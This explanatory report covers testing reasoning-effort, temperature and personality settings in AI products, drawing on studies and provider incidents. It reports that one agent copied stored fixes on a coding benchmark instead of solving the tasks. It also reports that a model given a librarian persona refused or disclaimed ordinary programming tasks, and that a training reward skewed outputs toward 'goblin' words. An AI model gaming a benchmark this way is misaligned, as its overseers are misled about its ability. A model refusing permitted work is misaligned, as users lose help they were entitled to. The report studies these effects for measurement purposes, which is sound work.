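Here b is the effort number, b_min is the lowest effort number used in training, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, and C is the maximum penalty. The penalty rate is k₀ at the lowest effort, and τ determines how fast it shrinks as effort rises.

The best length for a problem is the point at which one more token adds as much to the chance of solving it as it costs in penalty. DeepSeek assumes that the benefit of each further token shrinks exponentially, falling to about 37% of its value every s tokens. The best lengths at two effort levels then differ by

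ℓ(b₂) − ℓ(b₁) ≈ (s / τ) × (b₂ − b₁)

A problem has a large s if longer reasoning keeps helping. If τ were 25, going from effort 50 to 100 would add 200 tokens to a problem with an s of 100, and 20,000 tokens to one with an s of 10,000. DeepSeek offers this as a simplified motivation for its design, and real lengths can deviate from it. Still, it shows how a working effort setting could make almost no difference on easy questions.

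This kind of training does not guarantee better answers at higher effort levels. DeepSeek compared each reply only with other replies at the same effort level, so the model got no direct reward for doing better at 100 than at 50.

An effort menu can also switch models, as ChatGPT's does when a user moves from Extra High to Pro. Counting tokens is less useful across such a switch, because OpenAI tunes each model separately and warns that their thinking times are not directly comparable.

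### Counting the reasoning

The manipulation check for an effort setting is the ratio of the average number of reasoning tokens at high effort to the average at low effort. If the ratio is near 1, the test cannot show whether more reasoning helps, because the model reasoned about the same amount at both settings. Accuracy is a separate outcome, since a model can reason for three times as long and get the same questions right.

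Outsiders have to trust the provider's count of reasoning tokens. Most providers bill for the full reasoning but show users a summary at most, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). Moon (2026) points out in *The Price of Thinking* that a count of zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from a model with thinking switched off or from one that could have used thinking but didn't.

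Moon's main experiment gives reason to be cautious about small differences. Moon sent 30 problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, to Claude Sonnet 5 five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting. The documented default is high, so the two should have been equivalent. Accuracy was 92.7% with the explicit setting and 91.3% without it, a difference well within chance. But requests with the explicit setting cost about 15% more, and the 95% confidence interval for the extra cost excluded zero.

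Setting "high" explicitly may do something that the documentation leaves out. The order of the requests could also matter, since Moon always queued the explicit request first in each pair. Or the difference could be due to chance, because 30 problems is a small sample when the cost of a single high-effort request varies so much, with a median of 4 cents and a maximum of 59. A tester who found 15% more tokens at "high" than at "medium" would need to consider the same explanations.

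### Questions that need little reasoning

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two gpt-oss models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on six kinds of reasoning task at low, medium and high effort. On 168 arithmetic problems, both models used about the same number of reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort. Effort made more difference on tasks that already needed long reasoning, such as working out an order from a series of comparisons, but the choice of task still mattered much more.

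Hu and Wang conclude that the reasoning-effort setting is an upper limit on reasoning. Their arithmetic result fits that explanation, but it would fit equally well if the models had learned to adjust their reasoning to the setting, and OpenAI did train them to follow effort keywords. Tests on harder problems could distinguish the two explanations. A strict limit would cut off reasoning at about the same length on many different problems, while a learned adjustment would shorten it by different amounts.

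In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found even less reasoning when they asked Claude Opus 5 for single-letter answers to 18 dilemmas, such as one between consistency and mercy. They asked each question 40 times at each effort level and left the separate thinking setting at its default.

| Effort level | Runs with any reasoning, out of 720 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0% |
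| Medium | 0 | 0% |
| High | 24 | 3.3% |
| Xhigh | 81 | 11.2% |
| Max | 157 | 21.8% |

Reasoning became more common from high to max, so the setting clearly reached the model. A tester who compared only low and medium would have seen no reasoning at either level and might have concluded that the control was disconnected.

The model's choices did not change with effort. Won and colleagues scored how consistently it chose the same side of a dilemma, from 0 for an even split to 1 for the same choice every time. The average stayed between 0.925 and 0.961 at all five effort levels. Reasoning could still affect such choices, since even at max effort the model answered nearly four fifths of the questions without reasoning.

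In another batch at max effort, the same model reasoned in 492 of 720 runs. The dilemmas in that batch were in Korean and thinking was explicitly turned on, so either change could be responsible. The older Claude Opus 4.8, however, reasoned less often in Korean (150 of 717 runs) than in English (562 of 720). Testers should therefore measure an effort level's effect on a product using that product's own requests.

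### Hard problems

The best evidence that effort can improve answers comes from DeepSeek's tests of its own model at effort numbers from 25 to 100.

| | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MathArena Apex 2025 (hard competition mathematics), accuracy | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| MathArena Apex 2025, tokens per response | 29,100 | 86,100 |
| AIME 2026, tokens per response | 4,600 | 11,400 |
| Average accuracy on eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% |
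| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks for agents in a command line), success | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The response grew by 57,000 tokens on MathArena Apex and by 6,800 on AIME, as the formula predicts if longer reasoning helps on Apex problems. Accuracy rose by 40.3 points on Apex but by only 1.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the model already did well.

Customers of DeepSeek's API cannot get the whole 40-point gain, because it is measured from an effort number of 25 and the public levels low, high and max correspond to 50, 75 and 100. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, effort numbers between 60 and 80 give most of the accuracy of the maximum with less than half the tokens. With coding agents, more effort always used more tokens, but the success rate sometimes levelled off or dipped along the way.

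Difficulty also matters within a single test, where an average over mostly easy questions can hide an improvement on the hard ones. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares low and high effort on 160 reasoning problems, using the smaller of Hu and Wang's two models. High effort raised the total number of correct answers only from 132 to 138. On the 52 problems that people had found hardest, it raised the number from 28 to 36, so the number on the other 108 must have fallen by two.

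### When more effort makes things worse

Task difficulty cannot explain why higher reasoning effort sometimes lowers success. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply false or outdated information. In one kind of task, another agent reports that a failed software update is working, and the tested agent must check a dashboard and undo the update. Each agent could take at most 20 steps.

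The researchers ran ten models at three effort levels. Going from low to high effort raised the pass rates of four models by 2.3 to 7 points, changed those of five by less than 2 points, and sharply lowered the pass rate of one, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Tasks passed | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
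| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

At high effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out of steps on 89.2% of tasks, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 5. Lai and colleagues attribute this to repetitive loops of thinking and tool use. Checking everything twice may improve an agent's work when it has plenty of time, but the agent fails if it is still checking at step 20. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 12.8% of tasks with 20 steps and 29.2% with 40. More steps might help less when a model is stuck in a loop.

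A tester who compares effort levels in an agent should therefore record how often each level reaches the limit, and repeat the test with a higher limit. Otherwise the result may reflect the limit more than the setting. GPT-5.6 Luna's flat result needs a different explanation. It used 48% more tokens at high effort than at low, so the setting did affect the model, but the extra work hardly changed how many tasks it passed.

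Effort can also change how an agent gets its answers. Sun and colleagues tested eight models, partly on SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which agents fix faults in software. In the original version, an agent could find the correct fix in the project's stored history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Someone testing the effort setting on the original version would have mistaken some of the copying for better reasoning.

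The same researchers found that models often failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at xhigh that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved at high. However, each model attempted each task only once per level. When the researchers made four attempts on another test, such failures were about as common as expected by chance, so they are weak evidence that extra effort made any particular task harder.

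### Effort as a credence good

Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot tell how much of it they needed, even after using it. Car repairs are a standard example, because a driver whose car runs well after a garage replaces a part still doesn't know whether the old part would have lasted.

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues argued that reasoning effort is also a credence good. A user who gets a correct answer at high effort cannot tell whether low effort would have been enough, or see how much reasoning the provider did. The user could check whether low effort was enough by running the task again, but this is rarely worth doing.

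On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as it did at low effort, and it averaged 21.5 model calls per task instead of 5.4.

Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each level controls, including the token budget and the length of an agent's work. *CoIn* (2025) had already proposed that a trusted auditor check the charges. The auditor uses digital fingerprints of the hidden tokens to verify their number and tests whether their content is relevant to the question. This method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. *Token Inflation* (2026) argues that current audits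 still rely on indirect evidence, which a dishonest provider could manipulate, and that a stronger guarantee would have to tie the count to proof of the computation.

A perfect audit could prove that a customer received 20,000 reasoning tokens, but not that 2,000 would have been too few. Clear specifications would help customers compare levels, but they would not show whether a particular task needs the extra tokens either.

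The argument is strongest for someone with a single question. A business that handles thousands of similar requests can test a sample at every level and measure how much extra effort helps on average, so it has to take much less on faith when paying for it. If software can check the answers, the business can also start every task at the lowest level and retry only the failures at the highest. Sun and colleagues found that this did at least as well as always using the highest level, for every model and test. With GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, it raised success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Some of the improvement presumably comes from having a second attempt, whatever the effort level.

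### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed thinking levels

OpenAI added a thinking-time menu to ChatGPT in September 2025, after users complained that its GPT-5 Thinking model took too long. TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5’s thinking time for faster or smarter answers* reported that Plus subscribers could choose Standard or Extended, while Pro subscribers also got Light and Heavy. Extended offered more time for harder questions.

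On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened thinking time at the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. The same update unintentionally shortened thinking time at the Extended setting for GPT-5.2. OpenAI shortened thinking time at Standard slightly again on 3 February, then restored Extended on 4 February. Its release notes describe all these changes in an entry for 4 February and have no entries for the two earlier dates. For 25 days, people who chose Extended got less thinking time than OpenAI intended. They may still have got more than people who chose Standard, which had also been shortened, so a test that only compared the two settings could have missed the fault.

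Claude Code had three problems that spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the company's account of them:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the application seemed frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it released an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code went on deleting earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
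- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop with this instruction, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Only one of the changes at the two companies was plainly a failed control.

| Change | What kind of change it was | When the company explained it |
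|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Standard and Light shortened | Deliberate change under the same labels | 4 February, in the release notes |
| ChatGPT's Extended shortened | Failed control | 4 February, in the release notes |
| Claude Code's default lowered to medium | Changed default | When it took effect, in the application |
| Claude Code's earlier reasoning deleted | Bug that weakened every effort level | About 23 April, in Anthropic's account |
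| Brevity instruction added to Claude Code | System-prompt change with a side effect | About 23 April, in Anthropic's account |

Claude Code's effort control still worked after the default changed from high to medium, and anyone could switch back to high. Anthropic added notices and a more visible selector to remind users of this, but most kept the new default.

The deleted reasoning is harder to classify. A user who selected high effort still got the reasoning, and it counted towards their usage limits, but Claude Code then deleted most of it, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Counting reasoning tokens might not have exposed the fault, since the model had produced them. A tester would have needed to leave a session idle for an hour, resume it, and check whether Claude remembered why it had made its earlier decisions.

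### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The API was unaffected, so a researcher testing the same models there would have found nothing wrong.

The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the application displayed thinking, hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

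The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of testing, but the set of evaluations was too narrow. Anthropic found the drop only when it ran a broader set while removing lines of the system prompt one at a time. A drop of this size is also easy to miss by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, for example, a tester would need about 2,900 independent replies with the instruction and as many without it.

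Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as its customers. It says users made it possible to find the faults by sending feedback or posting examples it could reproduce.

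## Testing temperature settings

Providers have advertised temperature as a way to make a model more creative, accurate or repeatable. The setting only changes how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Whether that produces any of the advertised qualities depends on the model and the task.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the formula

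p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum is over all tokens. A high T brings the scores closer together, which makes the probabilities more even. The table gives the probability of the top-scoring token in two invented cases with three tokens each.

| Scores | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 and 0 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
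| 10, 1 and 0 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | 0.98 |

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the chance that the software picks one of the two lower-scoring tokens from 13% to about half. If the scores are 10, 1 and 0, the same change has almost no effect, even though the setting reaches the model and the formula works correctly.

The top_p setting can remove even this small effect. With top_p at 0.9, the software keeps only the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. When the scores are 10, 1 and 0, only the top token is left, so temperature makes no difference. Anyone testing temperature should therefore set top_p to 1 if the model allows it.

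Small effects at each step can add up over a long reply. If the candidate tokens at every step had scores of 10, 1 and 0, a 100-token reply would consist entirely of top-scoring tokens 98% of the time at T = 1, but only 17% of the time at T = 2. Many of the substitutions might be trivial, such as "big" for "large", so a test that compares replies word by word could find a clear difference that readers wouldn't care about.

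### Variety in stories

Google promises "more diverse or creative results," and diversity is easier to test than creativity. Diversity can only be measured across a group of replies, so the tester needs several replies to each prompt at each temperature.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum in reply to the same 44 prompts. A judge read one story and decided which of two others had a more similar narrative. Self-similarity is how often the judge chose a story from the same source as the first over one from a different source. It was 30.8% for the human stories, which were treated as a single source, and mostly between 80% and 90% for the larger models.

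The researchers then varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 on three versions of a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, from successive stages of its training. The earliest version had learned to follow instructions only by imitating example replies, and its self-similarity fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose. Temperature had little effect on the other two, which came from later stages that trained the model first on people's or models' preferences between replies and then with rewards.

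Following earlier research, D K and Hatzel suggest that this later training distorts the model's probabilities and makes temperature ineffective. If the training concentrates probability on a few tokens, the model's scores look more like 10, 1 and 0 than 2, 1 and 0. That would fit the results, but the researchers did not measure the probabilities.

Their measure could also have missed an effect, because the judge compared only stories from the same temperature setting. If every model's stories became more varied together, self-similarity could have stayed high. The judge in this part of the study was a small model that agreed with people 77% of the time.

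In another experiment, which serves as a positive control, the researchers showed the models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories were still much more like one another than like the human ones. The models may be bad at inventing varied plots, which would partly explain a weak result for temperature.

### Variety in molecules, ideas and ratings

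Temperature had a much clearer effect in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), in which Tao, Wang and colleagues asked LLaMA3-8B for molecules that would be easy to synthesise, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. The average structural difference between the molecules rose almost steadily throughout. The share of valid molecules that met the requirement held steady or improved slightly up to 1.0, so temperature worked as a diversity control in this task up to about that point. At 1.25 and 1.5 the share fell noticeably, which is a serious side effect.

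One likely reason for the contrast with the stories is that the model writes a molecule as a short string of symbols, and changing one symbol can produce a different molecule, whereas changing one word in a story rarely changes the plot. The result might also be weaker in a larger model, but Tao and colleagues varied the temperature only on the smaller one, LLaMA3-8B. At a temperature of 1, 56% of its molecules were successful, new and unique, compared with 21% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

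Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measured variety of meaning instead of wording. Their tasks included solving practical problems with everyday objects. At each step of a solution, they sampled ten possible continuations, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ P(c) × log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. H is 0 if all ten continuations mean the same, and about 2.3 if all ten differ and are equally likely. It rose with temperature across the models tested.

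With higher entropy, a model has more ideas to choose from, but its final idea isn't necessarily better. Across models and tasks, Tan and colleagues found only weak correlations between entropy and how well the finished solutions met the requirements. A setting that raises variety therefore produces the advertised "diverse" results, but not necessarily the advertised "creative" ones, if creative ideas have to be useful.

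Added variety can also be the wrong kind. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) had six models play people from the United States, Mexico and Chile and rate how strongly they would express various emotions, on a scale from 1 to 6. The paper measured the variety of the ratings as an effective number of categories, exp(H), where H is their entropy. This number is 1 if every rating is the same and 6 if all six are equally common. It averaged about 5 for humans in each country and about 3 for the models.

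The researchers then raised each model's temperature to the highest value that still gave coherent replies. Most models showed no significant change in variety, but without an equivalence test, this doesn't establish that variety stayed the same. Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek R1 became more varied, but Qwen's answers matched fewer of the human patterns, and its score for matching them fell from 4 to 1. A market researcher who raised the temperature to make simulated customers more realistic could get answers that were more varied but less like those of real customers.

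Earlier research also found disagreement between measures. In 2024, Peeperkorn and colleagues published a paper whose title asks whether temperature is "the creativity parameter" of language models. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the paper showed that temperature's effect depends on which aspect of the output is examined. Models have changed since then, but a claim that temperature "works" still needs to specify which quality of the output it affects and on which task.

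### Accuracy at low temperatures

Advice to use a low temperature for mathematics assumes that the most likely answer is right. If it is wrong, lowering the temperature makes that wrong answer more likely. Changing the temperature from 1 to T is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling them to add up to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling.

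Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token. If it answers a question correctly 70% of the time at T = 1, it will answer correctly 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84% of the time at T = 0.5. If it is right only 30% of the time at T = 1, the same change lowers this to 16%. Average accuracy over one question of each kind stays at 50%. Lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent, which improves accuracy only if the model's most likely answer is usually the right one.

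Tao and colleagues' results for molecules also suggest that a lower temperature is not always more accurate, since success did not improve below 1.0. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found a more obvious failure. They gave models the first 500 words of a text and asked them to continue it in the same style. At temperature 0, some models repeated one Czech sentence or paragraph indefinitely. GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a mode that only continues a text, imitated English style very well at temperature 1 but ranked second to last of all configurations at temperature 0.

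These were exceptions. Across all the models, the researchers found no systematic effect of temperature on style in either language. They combined dozens of grammatical and vocabulary features, such as past-tense verbs and pronouns, into measures of broader qualities, such as how narrative a text is. So an operator who wants a more formal or chattier product is unlikely to get it by changing the temperature.

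### Repeatability at temperature zero

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score at every step. The same request should then always give the same reply, and Milička and colleagues describe the setting as deterministic. But Anthropic tells developers who used temperature 0 to get the same reply each time that it "never guaranteed identical outputs".

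One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions. Providers' servers process many customers' requests together to save time, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the additions. The same request may therefore get slightly different scores at a busy time and a quiet one. This matters only when the two best tokens have nearly equal scores, but a single change can affect everything after it. Different hardware and software can have similar effects, as with the copies compared in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

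Long replies are more likely to vary because they contain more chances for a near-tie. If one token in 10,000 changed because of a near-tie, 0.1% of ten-token replies would be affected, compared with 9.5% of thousand-token replies. Short outputs, such as the random bits that Zhang and colleagues requested, can be highly repeatable in practice.

To test repeatability, a tester can send one request many times, at different hours, and count the distinct replies. A hundred identical replies would not prove that the system is deterministic, because if 3% of replies differed from the usual one, a hundred requests would still have about a 5% chance of showing no difference. Someone who needs exactly the same answer later should save the first one.

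### Which models still accept a temperature

Many recent models no longer let developers change the temperature, or allow it only when reasoning is off.

| Model | What happens to a custom temperature | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Error | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can cause an error | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently accepted | Anthropic |
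| GPT-5.2 | Accepted with reasoning effort at "none", the default | A forum user |
| GPT-5.4 | Accepted at the default effort | A forum user |
| GPT-5.5 | Not accepted at the default effort | A forum user |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Google |
| DeepSeek models in thinking mode | Ignored | DeepSeek |

Anthropic withdrew the temperature setting in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it told developers to set either temperature or top_p, but not both. From Opus 4.7 on, Opus models accept neither. Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model, has accepted neither since October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

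According to the same notes, Anthropic adds a watermark to Sonnet 4.6's text, but the watermark may be missing if the developer has changed the temperature. Developers couldn't tell from the label that a setting for randomness might also affect whether software can later identify the text as AI-written.

For OpenAI's models, the table relies on reports from developers who tried the setting. According to a list one developer posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings. The comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 comes from another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, which attributes the difference to the models' default settings. On such models, a developer who turns reasoning on to get better answers may lose control of the temperature.

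### Withdrawing a weak control

Rejecting an unsupported temperature setting is more honest than accepting and ignoring it. For example, a user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes the error returned for a temperature of 0.1: "Only the default (1) value is supported." Developers may still miss such an error if a gateway removes the setting before the request reaches the model.

It is harder to say whether a provider should withdraw a setting that works a little. The case for withdrawal is that people rely on temperature for things it cannot do. A laboratory that sets it to 0 may not save its outputs, and a novelist may keep raising it in the hope of a new plot. Anthropic recommends prompting instead, which at least lets users state what they want.

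Temperature did clearly increase variety in Tao and colleagues' molecules, so a chemist who lost the setting would lose something useful. Prompting is not always a good substitute, since D K and Hatzel's models still produced similar stories when asked for different ones. Nobody outside Anthropic can use its API to check whether temperature was a weak control on the Claude models that now reject it, and none of the studies described here varied it on those models.

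If temperature still has a measurable effect on a model, the provider could keep the control and solve most of the problem by describing it more accurately. The provider could say that higher values make the choice of tokens more random, that the effect on ideas varies by task, and that a setting of 0 does not guarantee identical replies.

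## Testing personality settings and system-prompt options

Temperature changes the probabilities a model uses to sample each token, but most personality settings are text. When a user picks a personality, the software adds a description of it to the system prompt. The model's training, the provider's other instructions and the conversation also influence the output, and they can weaken the description's effect.

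In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a prototype chatbot with eight personality sliders, such as Vibrancy and Subservience, each with five positions. With every message, the software added the sliders' current values and a definition of each position to the prompt, but the model itself stayed the same. Such a slider is connected if moving it changes the prompt, but it affects the chatbot's behavior only if the model follows the new text.

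### ChatGPT's presets

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's personality presets in November 2025 and added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, lists and emojis a month later. iClarified's *OpenAI Adds Granular Personality and Tone Controls to ChatGPT* describes these controls as drop-down menus, though people often call them sliders. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, feedback from users who missed the warmth of GPT-4o, an older model, helped shape the controls.

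Some presets are advertised as changing content as well as tone. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* says that Candid should give "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs", so a tester should count the risks its replies mention as well as rate their bluntness. OpenAI's sample replies also differ in substance. Default responds to a request for quick advice before a big presentation by recommending a deep breath, eye contact and a pause, while Efficient recommends choosing one core message and repeating it.

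The default personality can change too. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. A tester who compared Friendly with Default before and after that date might have found a smaller difference afterward, even if Friendly had not changed.

On 17 March 2026, OpenAI retired a preset called Nerdy and moved its users to the default, saying it wanted to simplify the options and improve response quality. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a strange side effect of the preset.

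The system prompt for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI had also trained its models to fit the personality, using a reward that turned out to favour replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Some of this gap could reflect what Nerdy's users asked about, since they chose the setting themselves. But OpenAI also compared samples from training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

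A test that compared Nerdy with Default would have missed part of the side effect, because training for Nerdy had also changed Default. The tester would also have needed to compare Default with an older model's Default. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

### Answers to a personality questionnaire

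A personality setting can affect a model at four levels: its answers to a personality questionnaire, its tone, the substance of its advice, and its choices in a task. Test results at one level provide little evidence about the others.

Personality settings are easiest to test with a questionnaire. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, to adopt a low, medium or high level of five personality traits, then gave it a standard questionnaire that scores each trait out of 60.

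| Trait | Score when asked for about 10 | When asked for about 30 | When asked for about 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 29 | 36 | 50 |
| Conscientiousness | 26 | 39 | 55 |
| Extraversion | 21 | 35 | 53 |
| Agreeableness | 26 | 42 | 51 |
| Neuroticism | 14 | 34 | 55 |

The scores always moved in the requested direction, but often not far enough. Openness, for example, rose by 21 points between the low and high settings instead of the intended 40. The model came much closer to the low target for neuroticism than for the four more desirable traits, perhaps because its training favours desirable traits.

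The scores also shifted with context. With no preset, when Yu and colleagues told the model to imagine that it had been through a divorce, its extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6. With extraversion preset to high, the extraversion score fell by only 3.3 points, so the preset seemed to make the trait more stable. However, the prompt told the model to take the situation into account, so some change was to be expected.

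A personality questionnaire records how a model describes itself, which may not match how it behaves. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) cites research showing that questionnaire scores shift when someone slightly rewords the questions and fail to predict behaviour. A company that advertises an "empathetic" chatbot therefore needs better evidence than a high score for agreeableness.

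### Tone and the substance of advice

Brennan and Cheong built 17 characters that used the same model, tools and chat interface and differed only in their written descriptions. Every character answered the factual questions correctly, but their tone, framing and humour varied sharply.

The characters also differed in how much they told the user. When asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character described as an advanced physics student added that the result differs in computer arithmetic. Marking the answers only as right or wrong would not have shown this difference.

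Brennan and Cheong asked a sceptical character and an earnest one how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel and what to do about a co-worker who takes credit for the user's work. The replies contained 14 distinct pieces of advice. Both characters gave eight of them, the sceptic alone gave four, and the earnest character alone gave two. For the co-worker, both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly identical wording. Only the sceptic recommended documenting the evidence before going to a manager.

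An employee might care much more about that omission than about the tone. But this test compared two characters on two requests, and two replies from the same character might also differ by a few suggestions. Comparing replies from the same character (an A/A comparison) would show how many of the differences came from the personality.

### Choices in tasks

The clearest example of a personality changing what a model does comes from programming. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 12 programming tasks, with five attempts at each task under each of four system prompts. One prompt had no personality, and the others contained biographies of a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer and a research librarian.

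| Personality | Tests passed by Claude Opus 4.8's code | Tests passed by GPT-5.5's code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% |
| Thorough engineer | 87% | 96% |
| Minimalist engineer | 90% | 96% |
| Research librarian | 67% | 95% |

The librarian's biography did not mention programming, but in 55 of 60 replies Opus added a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer." Twelve replies contained no code. If those 12 passed no tests, they account for about three quarters of the drop in Opus's score. GPT-5.5 added no disclaimers and refused no tasks.

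Salomon and colleagues had planned to compare the models' scores, but they noticed and counted the refusals only afterwards. The same personality text barely changed one model's score but greatly lowered the other's, so an operator who changes models should test every personality again. No personality improved the scores, but the tasks were too easy to leave much room for improvement.

A personality can also change decisions that its text doesn't mention. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a surgery department in which seven AI agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression. The medical evidence stayed the same, and only the prompts for the chair and the chair's deputy changed. The chair decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs without a personality, 93% with an autocratic one and 2% with an avoidant one. Surgery remained the plan in nearly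 all runs, so the personality mainly changed the timing.

Some of this was ordinary instruction-following, because the autocratic prompt told the chair to decide quickly. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of the prompts that described only traits, such as a fear of complaints, and didn't mention treatment or tests. This version produced 57% of the original effect for the autocratic chair and 76% for the avoidant one. By those figures, the autocratic chair would still have operated immediately in about 78% of runs, and the avoidant chair in about 15%.

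With the autocratic and avoidant chairs, all three runs of the same case agreed in 85% to 90% of cases, compared with 50% without a personality. This doesn't necessarily mean these chairs were more reliable, because a chair that nearly always makes the same decision will produce matching runs whatever the evidence. Bai and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce 81% to 86% agreement.

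### What a role gains and costs

Operators often give a model a professional role to get better answers. Ji, Lee and colleagues tested this in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), using real requests in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist. They wrote a second version of each request without the role and added the same checkable instructions to both, such as a word count or a ban on commas. The table shows how the role changed the scores of five of the eight models, in percentage points.

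| Model | Strict instruction-following | Expert depth | Complete, usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 |

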